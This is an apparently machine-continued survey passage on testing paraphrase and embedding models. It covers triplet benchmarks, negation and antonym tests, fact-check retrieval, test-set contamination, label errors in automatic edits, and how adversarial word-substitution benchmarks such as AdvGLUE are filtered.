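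Estimating a model's ordinary error rate requires choosing the edits before looking at its answers. TextFlint's standard edits and the PAWS pairs meet this condition because they were produced without using the model under test. The Adversarial Paraphrasing Task meets it only partly. Its workers revised their sentences based on results from BLEURT and the NLI model, not from the detector that Nighojkar and Licato later tested. But BLEURT is built on BERT and the detector on the closely related RoBERTa, so sentences that BLEURT scores as dissimilar may well be difficult for the detector.

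The worst-case figure matters for some uses, such as plagiarism detection, because a student can keep rewording a copied passage until the software accepts it, much as Shi and Huang's program does. People asking questions on Quora aren't trying to avoid detection, so random edits better indicate how often the site would fail to merge their duplicate questions.

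## Text embeddings and large language models on the same tests

Text embedding models return a similarity score instead of a label. Search systems use these scores to pick the closest match from many sentences, so a paraphrase has to score higher than a sentence that looks similar but means something else.

### Triplets instead of labels

A triplet test uses an original sentence, a paraphrase of it and an altered version with a different meaning. The model passes if the paraphrase scores higher than the altered version. Here is one triplet with invented cosine values:

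- Original: "The morning flight from New York to Florida left three hours late."
- Paraphrase: "The morning flight to Florida departed New York after a three-hour delay." Cosine with the original: 0.88.
- Altered version: "The morning flight from New York to Florida left three hours early." Cosine with the original: 0.96.

The model fails, because 0.88 is lower than 0.96. It would have passed if the altered version had scored 0.87. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, define triplet accuracy over n triplets as

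TACC = (1/n) Σ I[cosine(sᵢ, pᵢ) > cosine(sᵢ, fᵢ)],

where s is the original, p the paraphrase, f the altered version, and I is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not. Random scores would give 50%. A model that relies on word overlap can do much worse than that, because the altered version usually shares more words with the original than the paraphrase does.

Models use different parts of the similarity scale, so a score of 0.8 means little unless one knows which model produced it. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) looked at sentence pairs that people had rated as almost unrelated. Most models gave these pairs cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family's were between 0.6 and 1. Comparing two scores from the same model avoids this problem.

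Triplet accuracy can still overstate how well a model would work for a website that has to choose a cut-off. For example, a model might give 0.97 to the paraphrase and 0.96 to the altered version in one triplet, and 0.80 and 0.75 in another. It ranks both triplets correctly, but any cut-off low enough to accept the paraphrase at 0.80 also accepts the altered sentence at 0.96. Li and colleagues therefore also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen altered version from any triplet. In this example the AUC is 75%, because the paraphrase scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons.

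Models fail some very simple triplets. In one of Cao's examples, the original is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", the paraphrase is "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and the altered version negates the original. None of nine models scored the paraphrase higher than the negation. One scored both 0.95, and gte-base-en-v1.5 scored the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94.

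### One, two and three swaps

A search system may have to choose among several inexact matches, some closer in meaning than others. Peng, Weir and Weeds (2023), in *Testing Paraphrase Models on Recognising Sentence Pairs*, tested whether scores fall as a sentence moves further from the original meaning. They took paraphrase pairs from PAWS and swapped two words or phrases of the same type in one sentence of each pair, then added a second and a third swap. One question starts as "Was increased funding to protect Benghazi before the attack denied by Congress". The first swap exchanges "funding" and "attack", the second "Benghazi" and "Congress", and the third "increased" and "denied".

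The model scores the original question against its true paraphrase and against each of the three swapped versions. The true paraphrase should score highest, followed by the versions with one, two and three swaps. Scoring by word overlap would tend to rank the swapped versions above the paraphrase, because they contain exactly the same words as the original question.

Peng and colleagues compared models that read both sentences together (BERT and RoBERTa) with models that encode each sentence separately (SimCSE and two Sentence-BERT models). BERT and RoBERTa had been fine-tuned on QQP and both parts of PAWS. The table shows how often each model ranked the true paraphrase first; guessing would give 25%. For the "reworded" columns, the researchers back-translated the true paraphrase through German to reduce its word overlap.

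| Model | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, reworded | Quora | Quora, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.57% | 67.00% | 69.84% | 65.08% |
| RoBERTa | 85.31% | 74.00% | 76.19% | 73.02% |
| SimCSE, based on BERT | 41.97% | 31.00% | 71.43% | 31.75% |
| Sentence-BERT (MiniLM) | 35.60% | 26.00% | 74.60% | 28.57% |
| Sentence-BERT (DistilRoBERTa) | 28.44% | 15.00% | 66.67% | 4.76% |

On the original Quora questions, the embedding models look about as good as BERT. But the true paraphrases there have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.95, so they contain almost the same words as the swapped versions. Rewording them lowered the overlap to 0.60, and the embedding models fell to between 5% and 32%, while BERT lost fewer than 5 points. With only 63 Quora groups, the margin of error is about 11 points, but the embedding models lost far more than that. DistilRoBERTa put the true paraphrase first in just 3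 of the 63 groups, despite being trained specifically on paraphrase data.

To measure the whole ordering, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation. For four sentences it is

ρ = 1 − (Σd²) / 10,

where d is the difference between a sentence's correct rank and the rank the model gave it. A perfect order gives 1. If the true paraphrase drops to second place and nothing else changes, two sentences are each one place off, so ρ is still 0.8. If it drops to last place, ρ is −0.2.

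On Wikipedia, RoBERTa put the true paraphrase first more often than BERT, but its average correlation was lower (0.70 against 0.73), so it must have been worse at ordering the three swapped versions. This is possibly because a classifier that is confident none of the three is a paraphrase scores them all near zero, and the tiny differences between those scores are mostly noise. It is also debatable whether a model should rank these sentences at all, since one swap already changes the question's meaning and further swaps often turn it into nonsense.

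As classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa recognised nearly all the true paraphrases but often accepted sentences with one swap as paraphrases too. They began to do better with two swaps. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used the language model GPT-2 to add new information to the end of one sentence. Accuracy dropped sharply when GPT-2 added five tokens and improved substantially only when it added at least twenty. These models therefore tend to miss small changes in meaning, even after training on PAWS.

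### Editing the meaning and writing a new sentence

Sentence Smith makes altered sentences by editing a representation of the meaning instead of the words. It works in four steps:

1. A parser turns the sentence into an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph that records who does what to whom.
2. A rule changes one part of the graph.
3. A generator writes a new sentence from the edited graph.
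4. An NLI model compares the new sentence with the original. The pair stays in the test only if the model is more than 90% confident that they contradict each other.

Li and colleagues applied five rules and tested 29 English embedding models, most of them small enough to run with little computing power. The examples below are invented edits of "The big tiger bites the snake". The last column shows how often an altered sentence scored at least as high as the true paraphrase.

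| Edit | Example | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | The small tiger bites the snake. | 30.96% |
| Negation | The big tiger does not bite the snake. | 29.17% |
| Role swap | The snake bites the big tiger. | 20.84% |
| Removed detail | The big tiger bites. | 10.33% |
| More general word | The big tiger bites the animal. | 8.69% |

Replacing a word with a more general one is the easiest edit to detect, which is surprising because it changes the meaning so little. The filter offers a better explanation than the one Li and colleagues give. A tiger that bites a snake also bites an animal, so this pair is not a contradiction and the filter would remove it. The pairs that survive must have changed in some bigger way. In one of them, an auction house "gave up" a gun belt instead of having "sold" it. Only 5% to 8% of the final altered sentences come from this edit. Li and colleagues think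 the result is plausible because the change is subtle, but a subtle change should be harder to tell from a paraphrase.

The results also depend heavily on where the true paraphrases come from. Li and colleagues took 1,737 triplets from PAWS and 11,456 from a collection of paraphrases written by ChatGPT. The average Jaccard overlap with the originals is 0.90 for the PAWS paraphrases and 0.40 for the ChatGPT ones.

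| Model | Triplet accuracy, PAWS | Triplet accuracy, ChatGPT paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 95.5% | 82.0% |
| ember-v1 | 96.0% | 76.0% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 91.3% | 70.5% |
| LaBSE | 97.3% | 55.3% |
| komninos | 91.4% | 32.6% |

The last model, komninos, averages word vectors and so ignores word order. It gets 91.4% on PAWS because the true paraphrase has almost the same words as the original, while most of the edits change or add a word. PAWS is difficult for a classifier that has to reject reordered sentences, but its paraphrases make an easy triplet test. On the ChatGPT paraphrases, where the altered sentence shares more words with the original than the paraphrase does, komninos does much worse than chance.

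Embedding models that rank high on MTEB, a large public benchmark covering search, classification and many other tasks, can rank much lower in Sentence Smith. The two rankings of these 29 models have a correlation of only 0.54. The model cde-small-v1 ranks first on MTEB but 19th in Sentence Smith, while sentence-t5-large ranks first in Sentence Smith but 16th on MTEB.

Li and colleagues also tested the models on less clear-cut pairs, which the NLI model labelled neutral with 50% to 80% probability. The accuracy of sentence-t5-large on ChatGPT paraphrases fell from 82.0% to 72.6%. The ranking of the models hardly changed (correlation 0.91), so the main test identifies the better models, but it probably overstates how well they handle subtle differences.

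### Comparing each sentence with a translation

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extends Sentence Smith to other languages. It edits an English sentence with the same AMR method, then compares the original and the edited sentence with a translation of the original. For example, given a Romansh sentence meaning "The doctor believes the treatment works", the model has to score the correct English sentence higher than "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". The test covers more than 275 languages and uses three collections of translated texts. It keeps four of Sentence Smith's five edits, omitting the removal of a detail.

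Negation was the easiest edit on all three collections in ALEE but nearly the hardest in Sentence Smith. The table shows the accuracy for each edit. The ALEE figures are averages of the published scores of 17 models, and the Sentence Smith figures are 100% minus the share of models fooled.

| Edit | Sentence Smith, English | ALEE, 200 languages | ALEE, 61 languages | ALEE, 275 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
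| Negation | 70.8% | 83.7% | 84.1% | 76.8% |
| Antonym | 69.0% | 79.9% | 83.1% | 70.3% |
| Role swap | 79.2% | 78.6% | 80.7% | 71.1% |
| More general word | 91.3% | 79.2% | 83.2% | 70.8% |

Negation became easier, and substituting a more general word became much harder. On the 61-language collection, negation is ahead by only about one point and is the easiest edit for just 9 of the 17 models.

### Why the two studies disagree about negation

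The disagreement probably comes mostly from how the triplets are built. In Sentence Smith, the altered sentence is an edited copy of the English sentence that the model compares it with. Adding "not" leaves nearly every word in place, so the altered sentence shares far more words with the original than a freely worded paraphrase does. In ALEE, neither English sentence shares many words with the Romansh one, apart from names. The negated sentence therefore loses its overlap advantage, and the model can use the presence or absence of a negation in the translation.

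LaBSE is the only model in both studies. It got 55.3% right on Sentence Smith's ChatGPT paraphrases, barely above chance, but averaged between 82% and 92% on the three collections in ALEE. LaBSE's developers trained it to match sentences with their translations, which makes it especially well suited to ALEE, so the gap is probably larger than it would be for other models.

The change for general words comes from the filter. ALEE rejects an altered sentence only if the NLI model finds entailment in both directions or is more than 80% confident of entailment in one, so it keeps many neutral pairs that Sentence Smith would discard. General-word edits make up 14% to 18% of ALEE's altered sentences, against 5% to 8% of Sentence Smith's, and the additional ones are likely to be subtler.

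Which edits are easiest also depends on the model. Negation isn't the easiest edit for LaBSE on any of the three collections, and it is among the hardest for nomic-embed-text-v2-moe. By contrast, multilingual-e5-large-instruct got 94.5% of negations right on the 200-language collection and between 88% and 91% of the other edits. The researchers instructed this model to represent every detail of the text, which may have helped. But some models without this instruction also did best on negation, so the instruction cannot be the whole reason.

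The effect of language is harder to separate from these other factors, because ALEE changed the language, the filter and most of the models at once. Testing ALEE's models on its English sentences, with an English paraphrase in place of the translation, would show how much of the difference comes from word overlap. Until then, any finding that negation is hard or easy applies only to the kind of triplet tested.

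Models do worse on longer texts in ALEE, even though only one sentence in them changes. Accuracy fell by about 15% from single sentences to paragraphs in the 61-language collection and by 16% in the 275-language one. Models also did worse in languages with less text on the web. The correlation between accuracy in a language and the amount of text in that language in a widely used pretraining corpus was 0.77 for the 200-language collection and 0.73 for the 275-language one.

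### Negation and antonyms together

The SemAntoNeg benchmark tests how well models handle a negation combined with an antonym, which together usually preserve a sentence's meaning. Each item has one sentence and three candidates, and the model has to pick the paraphrase. For example, the sentence might be "The road is not safe", with the candidates "The road is safe", "The road is dangerous" and "The road is not dangerous". The correct answer is "The road is dangerous", although it shares the fewest words with the original. Random guessing would score 33.33%.

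Cao compared eight general-purpose embedding models, trained for many tasks, with two older Sentence-BERT models. The first column shows results from a simpler test, in which the model chooses between a close paraphrase and a plain negation of the original. Random guessing would score 50% on this test.

| Model | Simple negation | SemAntoNeg |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 79.27% | 47.12% |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 79.82% | 64.68% |
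| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 83.64% | 65.80% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 76.36% | 68.87% |
| Average of eight general-purpose models | 77.25% | 58.64% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (older) | 71.45% | 31.32% |
| all-roberta-large-v1 (older) | 73.82% | 35.32% |
| Average of two older models | 72.63% | 33.32% |

The general-purpose models lead by less than 5 points on simple negation but by 25 points on SemAntoNeg. The older models' average matches chance almost exactly, though they aren't necessarily guessing. Cao's explanation is that they tend to choose the candidate with the highest word overlap. Similarly, the RoBERTa model in CheckList recognised a single negation but failed most pairs in which a negation and an antonym cancelled out.

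Cao also found that the embeddings contain more information about negation than the ordinary cosine uses. The cosine is a sum with one term for each entry in the vectors. For an original t, its paraphrase p and its altered version n, entry k contributes

vₖ = tₖpₖ / (|t| |p|) − tₖnₖ / (|t| |n|)

to the difference between the two cosines. A positive value means that the entry helps to put the paraphrase ahead. Cao averaged these values over some training examples, scaled them so that the largest was 1, and gave each entry the weight

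wₖ = exp(a v̄ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a v̄ⱼ),

where v̄ₖ is the scaled average and a controls how strongly the weights favour helpful entries. The embedding model itself stays the same.

Weights learned from 200 SemAntoNeg examples raised the general-purpose models' average on other examples from 59.2% to 73.7%. Weights learned from simple negations raised their average on the full benchmark by only 2.4 points. The embeddings therefore contain the useful information, but the entries that help with "not" alone are mostly different from those that help when "not" is combined with an antonym. The gain from 200 examples may also partly reflect patterns in how the benchmark's creators wrote its sentences.

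### Embeddings from large language models

Developers now also build embedding models from large language models with billions of parameters. On SemAntoNeg, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct scored 81.78%, the best result in Cao's study. But SFR-Embedding-2_R, which is about as large, scored 58.52%, and the smaller gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct scored 55.03%. Both scores are below the 59.2% average of the much smaller general-purpose models on the same examples.

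ALEE reports similar results for newer models. The 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameter versions of Qwen3-Embedding averaged 69.1%, 75.2% and 80.1% across the three collections. Size helps within this family, but LaBSE averaged 87.9% with roughly a tenth as many parameters as the largest of them. A model's training objective seems to matter at least as much as its size.

Some researchers skip the additional training and read a sentence's embedding directly from a language model's internal values. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) compared such embeddings with older ones. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write sentences based on 1,200 words, along with versions containing a synonym, an antonym, a negation or shuffled words. In every model, antonyms and negations changed the embeddings less than the researchers had expected, which they suspect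 is because the sentences shared so many words. SimCSE, a small model from 2021, was often better than the large models at comparing whole sentences.

None of these embedding tests includes an edit that specifically changes a number. Their results on antonyms and negation don't show how embeddings handle changed numbers, because on MNLI larger models improved much more on antonyms than on numbers.

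### Inserting "not" and inserting "the"

A low score for a negated sentence is only useful if a harmless change doesn't lower the score just as much. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) therefore compared the effects of adding a negation and adding an article to a sentence. The added word was "not", "a" or "the" in English, and "niet", "de" or "het" in Dutch. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between each new sentence and the original.

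Plotting how often each cosine value occurs gives one curve for the negations and one for the articles, which the researchers call Concept Separation Curves. They scale each curve to sum to 1 and calculate the overlap as

overlap = Σᵢ min(aᵢ, nᵢ),

where aᵢ and nᵢ are the heights of the article and negation curves at cosine value i. An overlap of 0 means that the model separates the two changes completely, and 1 means that it treats them alike.

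| Model | Short Dutch skill descriptions | Dutch web text | English web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP, a Dutch BERT model | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| LaBSE | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| TF-IDF | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| MPNET | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

GroNLP separates the two kinds of insertion almost perfectly in short Dutch phrases, but much less well in longer Dutch text. An added word is a smaller part of a long sentence, so both kinds have less effect there. GroNLP does badly in English, as expected for a model trained on Dutch.

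TF-IDF only counts words and gives rare ones more weight, yet its overlap on the skill descriptions is fairly low (0.30). This is probably because "niet" is much rarer than "de" or "het" in such descriptions, so adding it moves the vector further. Good separation on this test can therefore come from word frequency and doesn't prove that a model represents negation.

The MPNET result may also be unreliable. Many of its cosines were close to −1, so adding a single word almost reversed the vector. Keuren and colleagues conclude that the model reacts mainly to the positions of words. But all-mpnet-base-v2, an embedding model built on MPNET, got 91% of Sentence Smith's PAWS triplets right, which would be hard to do with such unstable vectors. The researchers' method of extracting the embeddings may have caused the problem.

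### When a negated claim should still match

Ignoring "not" is sometimes correct, as when fact-checkers use embeddings to see whether someone has already checked a claim. The same fact-check settles both "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" and "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu", even though they are not paraphrases. *When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats negation as an edit that should not change the result.

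They used the language model GPT-4o to edit claims in several ways and measured how far the right fact-check dropped in the search results. They used mean average precision, which scores a claim with one matching fact-check as 1/r when that fact-check is ranked r-th, so falling from first to second place halves the claim's score. The table shows the change in mean average precision, in points, on a set of tweets matched with full fact-check articles. The slang column includes abbreviations and spelling errors.

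| Model | Negation | Heavy slang and typos | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | +2.67 | −17.58 | −14.08 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | −0.42 | −11.21 | −8.64 |
| sentence-t5-large | −16.71 | −7.57 | −8.15 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | +0.91 | −4.22 | −1.74 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | +0.12 | −3.00 | −3.36 |

The best model in Sentence Smith, sentence-t5-large, loses the most points here when a claim is negated. On a second set of tweets, it lost 27.2 points. Magomere and colleagues attribute this to its training on NLI data, where it learned to place contradictory sentences far apart. The first three models in the table all appear in Sentence Smith, and their ranking on negation there is the reverse of their ranking here. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but they show that the same sensitivity to "not" can raise a model's score on one test and lower it on another.

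NV-Embed-v2 and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, both based on a 7-billion-parameter language model, performed best on slang and dialect. The large models still scored lower when GPT-4o replaced all the names in a claim, and NV-Embed-v2 lost 12.95 points. Replacing a name changes the correct answer in CheckList's paraphrase test, but here the researchers assume that a claim about "a Harvard study" and one about "an Oxford study" need the same fact-check.

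Adding a second model that reads the claim and each candidate together recovered only part of the loss. After the second model reordered the top 50 results, sentence-t5-large was still 11.83 points worse on negated claims than on the originals.

### Asking a large language model directly

When a large language model reads both sentences and judges whether they mean the same thing, the wording of the prompt acts much like a cut-off, as Llama 3's results on MRPC showed. Michail and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt based on how strict the application needs to be. Across the ten datasets in PARAPHRASUS, they also found trade-offs between models that would not be visible in any single dataset.

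On a test that contains only non-paraphrases, a stricter prompt alone can raise the score. If a model answers "same" to 40% of antonym swaps under a loose prompt and 20% under a strict one, its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, although it has learned nothing about antonyms. Researchers can avoid this by giving the model a triplet and asking which sentence matches the original, provided they also swap the order of the two options.

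The fact-checking study directly tested GPT-4o in a similar role. After one copy of the model had edited a claim, another decided whether the result still made the same claim and sounded natural. When Magomere and colleagues compared its decisions with human judgements, every edit it accepted was valid, but it accepted only 55.67% of the valid ones. Because the prompt combined meaning with naturalness, the figure doesn't show how many of the rejections were about meaning.

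Asking a model how two sentences differ is more informative than asking only whether they mean the same thing. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, sorts paraphrases into types by which words or structures change. A model that only answers "same" or "different" may be right for the wrong reason, so requiring it to identify the change makes it find the evidence for its answer. For example, "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same without sharing a word, while removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses its meaning.

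Whether replacing a word preserves a sentence's meaning also depends on context. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" can describe the same situation, but disliking chihuahuas is not the same as disliking dogs. Wahle reports that even advanced models struggle to identify paraphrase types. Models he trained on these types were better at finding duplicate Quora questions than models trained only on "same" and "different" labels. They also reached 89.6% accuracy at detecting plagiarism from Wikipedia, compared with 78.4% for people.

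*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) examines a related practical problem, spotting errors in machine-written paraphrases.

PARAPHRASUS dates from 2024 and Wahle's dissertation from 2025, so neither covers models released in 2026. Llama 3's errors are not evidence that a current model would make the same ones. A current model with strong general ability could still fail on some antonym swaps or changed numbers. BERT and RoBERTa, for example, had almost equal scores on QQP but very different failure rates in CheckList.

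### Public test pairs in the training data

A high score from a new model may also have an uninteresting cause. PAWS has been freely available online, with its labels, since 2019, and QQP for even longer. Large language models train on huge amounts of web text, which may include copies of both. If a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the test pairs and has accuracy a on the rest, its score is

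m + (1 − m)a.

If a model had memorised half the answers and got 70% of the other half right, it would score 85%. Someone who saw only the total could not tell it apart from a model that gets 85% of new pairs right.

Sentence Smith and ALEE reduce this problem because they can generate as many new altered sentences as a researcher wants, but their starting material is public. Sentence Smith uses true paraphrases from PAWS, so a model trained on PAWS may already have learned to place each pair close together. ALEE uses published translations. If a model has seen an English sentence next to its translation during training, it may score that sentence higher than any edited version, regardless of whether the edit changed the meaning.

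A safer test would apply the same edits to text written after the model's training ended. Comparing the model's scores on the new pairs and the public ones would give an estimate of how much memorisation contributes, as long as the new sentences are about as difficult as the old.

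## Whether the test pairs are correctly labelled and natural

A program that edits thousands of sentence pairs usually labels them by a fixed rule, for example that an antonym swap makes the answer "different". The rule is wrong for some pairs, and a model that answers those pairs correctly is marked wrong. Other pairs have the right label but wording that nobody would use, so a low score on them may have little to do with how well the model handles real questions.

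### How an edit produces a wrong label

An antonym swap can produce a wrong label when the program picks the wrong sense of a word. "In" and "out" are opposites when they describe a direction, but "How do I fill in a visa form?" and "How do I fill out a visa form?" mean the same. A program that made this swap would label the pair "different". TextFlint's antonym generator would not make this swap because it changes only nouns and some adjectives.

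Using an antonym for the wrong sense of a word doesn't always make the label wrong. "You can get an all-inclusive hardware", from Naik and colleagues' test, is nonsense, but it is certainly not a paraphrase of the original sentence about a package. The error is a worse problem in NLI, where the pair is labelled "contradiction", because a person could get both the package and the hardware.

Yes-or-no questions cause a different error. The statements "It is safe to eat raw eggs" and "It is dangerous to eat raw eggs" contradict each other, but the questions "Is it safe to eat raw eggs?" and "Is it dangerous to eat raw eggs?" ask for the same information, since answering one also answers the other. The two questions are duplicates by Quora's standard of identical intent. TextFlint's swap of "boy" for "girl" has the same weakness, because it changes the meaning of "How can I tell if this boy loves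 me?" but not of "Is my baby a boy?"

Two yes/no questions that differ only in a pair of opposites are equivalent only if the opposites cover every possibility. "Is the soup hot?" and "Is the soup cold?" are different questions because the soup may be lukewarm. Questions with "which" or "why" also change meaning when a word is replaced with its opposite. For example, "Which fruit is low in fat?" and "Which fruit is high in fat?" have different answers.

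A changed number may not matter to the person asking. Read strictly, "What are the 10 best books about investing?" and "What are the 12 best books about investing?" are different questions, but a website would probably want one page for both. *DuQM* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a set of Chinese search questions, contains a harder case. Its annotators labelled "Is blood pressure 130/100 high?" and "Is blood pressure 120/100 high?" as different. By the usual medical thresholds, the 100 alone makes both readings high, so the answer to both questions is yes. Whether the questions are equivalent depends on whether those thresholds count as shared background knowledge.

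Reordering fails to change the meaning when the relation is symmetric, meaning that if it holds between A and B, it also holds between B and A. "Ann married Ben" and "Ben married Ann" describe the same wedding, but "Ann hired Ben" and "Ben hired Ann" describe different events. A program that uses only parts of speech cannot tell these verbs apart. Lists joined by "and" or "or" are also symmetric, and *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023) includes a rule that two questions are equivalent if they contain the same options in a different order.

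Labelling every word swap "different" would have been wrong for 33% of the Quora pairs and 12% of the Wikipedia pairs in Zhang and colleagues' PAWS data, according to the raters' votes.

### What people were asked to check

Annotators working for Naik and colleagues accepted the labels of 91 of 100 number edits and 86 of 100 antonym swaps, with margins of error of about 6 and 7 percentage points, respectively. Besides wrong word senses, Naik and colleagues attribute the errors to metaphors, statements about beliefs or possibilities, and conversational text, such as a sentence ending in a stray "yes" that the program changes to "no".

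These rates do not apply directly to paraphrase tests. Some pairs that fail as contradictions are still correctly labelled as non-paraphrases, which would lower the error rate. But a dataset of questions contains yes-or-no questions like the one about eggs, which would raise it.

For TextFlint, Gui and colleagues had three native speakers rate 100 original and edited texts for each kind of edit, scoring plausibility and grammaticality from 1 to 5. A plausible text was natural and made sense, and a grammatical text had no syntax errors.

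| Edit to paraphrase data | Plausibility, before | Plausibility, after | Grammaticality, before | Grammaticality, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym swap | 3.08 | 3.08 | 3.98 | 3.92 |
| Number change | 3.14 | 3.21 | 3.87 | 3.86 |

The edits hardly changed the ratings, which is good evidence that they don't make the text much worse. But neither scale measures whether the label is correct. "Is my baby a girl?" would score well because it is a good sentence, even though its label, "different", is wrong. The sentence about all-inclusive hardware is correctly labelled "different" but would score badly.

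Careful human labelling still leaves some errors. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had the language models GPT-4 and PaLM 2 judge 160 PAWS pairs, and the models disagreed with the label on 36. Two experts reviewed those 36 without seeing the original label or the models' answer, and agreed with the models on 10, or 6.2% of the 160 pairs. One pair wrongly labelled as a paraphrase changed a man's "twin Charles" to his "twin father Charles".

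The true rate could be higher, because the experts did not review pairs where the models and the label agreed. It could also be lower, because the experts judged whether the second sentence was consistent with the first, and a sentence that only leaves out a detail is consistent but not a strict paraphrase.

Nahum and colleagues corrected labels in three other datasets, covering summaries, dialogue and fact-checking. Across all four, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, while DeBERTa-v3, a model fine-tuned on the uncorrected labels, fell from second place to eighth out of nine. Some of GPT-4's gain came from the correction method, because every correction adopted the answer that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had both given. GPT-4o was not used to choose the pairs, and its accuracy still rose by 9 points, but it may give many of the same answers as GPT-4.

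The experts initially agreed on only 76% of the disputed pairs. When they discussed the rest, 69% of the label changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", so at least one of them had often missed a contradiction. Raters could easily miss a single changed word or number in the same way.

### Where the 65.5% figure comes from

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) discuss toolkits including TextFlint and TextAttack, and warn that the validity of automatic edits can be as low as 65.5%, which leaves more than a third of the sentences with wrong labels. They take this figure from *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, in which Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) tested neither TextFlint nor any paraphrase data.

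Zang and colleagues studied programs that replace words until a classifier misjudges whether a sentence is positive or negative. They sampled 200 edited sentences for each combination of program and classifier, and asked people to label them. The 65.5% is the lowest of six results and comes from an older program that they used for comparison. The other five range from 66.5% to 74.5%.

People agreed with the original label for only 90.0% of the unedited sentences, so editing accounts for about 25 of the 35 points of disagreement. The sample also contained only edits that had fooled a classifier. An edit that turns praise into criticism will count as fooling an accurate classifier, because the classifier's answer correctly changes while the label stays the same. Successful attacks are therefore likely to have more wrong labels than TextFlint's edits, which are made without looking at a model's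 answers.

### How AdvGLUE filters its pairs

Wang and colleagues built their own benchmark, AdvGLUE, from edits that should preserve the label. For QQP, they started with 1,000 question pairs:

1. Several programs searched for edits that fooled one of three targets: BERT, RoBERTa, or a group of RoBERTa models.
2. An edited pair stayed only if it also fooled the other two targets.
3. The researchers removed pairs in which word replacements or misspellings had altered more than 15% of the words. Where a program had restructured a whole sentence, they kept the versions most similar to the original.
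4. Five crowd workers who had passed a training test labelled each remaining pair. It stayed only if at least four agreed and their answer matched the original label.

On average, the eight attack methods caused errors on 42.3% of the QQP pairs that the target models had originally classified correctly. After filtering, that figure fell to 2.0%. Filtering removed 90% of the misspelling attacks, the smallest share for any method, and 98% of the attacks from one method that replaces words with BERT's suggestions. Agreement among the workers rose from 0.30 to 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

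These removal rates include examples removed for reasons other than a wrong label. In Wang and colleagues' breakdown, about 60% to 80% of examples were removed before any worker saw them, because they failed to fool the other targets or changed too many words. Of the remainder, 30% to 40% lacked agreement among workers and only 20% to 30% had a changed label. These figures do not support the paper's description of around 90% of the examples in all its tasks as changing the meaning or misleading annotators.

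The final QQP test has 422 pairs, 151 of them with misspellings. It has no added links or user names, because the researchers thought these might affect whether two questions are equivalent. TextFlint's TwitterType does add them. BERT-large scored 37.9% on the test, and T5-large, the best of the standard models, scored 63.0%. Most pairs were included because smaller or differently trained versions of BERT and RoBERTa misclassified them, so low scores for those two families are partly a result of the selection.

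### Four constraints on an edit

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists four constraints that an edit may have to satisfy, depending on its purpose, and illustrates them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Edit that violates it |
|---|---|
| The meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" |
| The grammar is correct | "Shall I compares thee" |
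| Few characters change | "a 5umm3r's day" |
| Readers don't suspect an edit | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

Morris and colleagues examined two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier fails. In one review, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Judges rated their agreement that the meaning had been preserved on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the 4 that Morris and colleagues consider acceptable.

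Earlier studies often asked people how "similar" two sentences were. Morris and colleagues object that people may call sentences similar when only a few words differ. That question would be particularly bad for antonym swaps and changed numbers, where changing one word can change the meaning.

The researchers next made TextFooler stricter. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences, and used a grammar checker to reject changes that introduced errors. On three sets of reviews, the meaning ratings rose to about 4, and the share of reviews for which TextFooler could fool BERT fell from 85–93% to 5–14%.

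Strict cut-offs discard good synonyms along with bad ones, so the lost successes were not all invalid. On short film reviews, lifting only the limit on word similarity raised the success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%. The rate for valid edits probably lies between the strict and loose results.

The first constraint applies only to label-preserving edits. For an antonym swap, the test should instead check that people agree the meaning has changed. A similarity cut-off cannot replace this check because embeddings often place antonyms close together.

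### Questions that people really typed

DuQM addresses unnatural wording by using only questions from the log of Baidu, a Chinese search engine. A program edits a logged question, and the new version stays only if a user has typed it too. Three annotators then label each pair, and a senior linguist checks a tenth of the labels. If fewer than 95% of those are right, the annotators start again.

However, what counts as natural depends on the setting. The first version of DuQM (2021) prints many examples as bare search phrases, such as "wife of Jackie Chan". The 2022 version prints these as full questions but reports the same scores.

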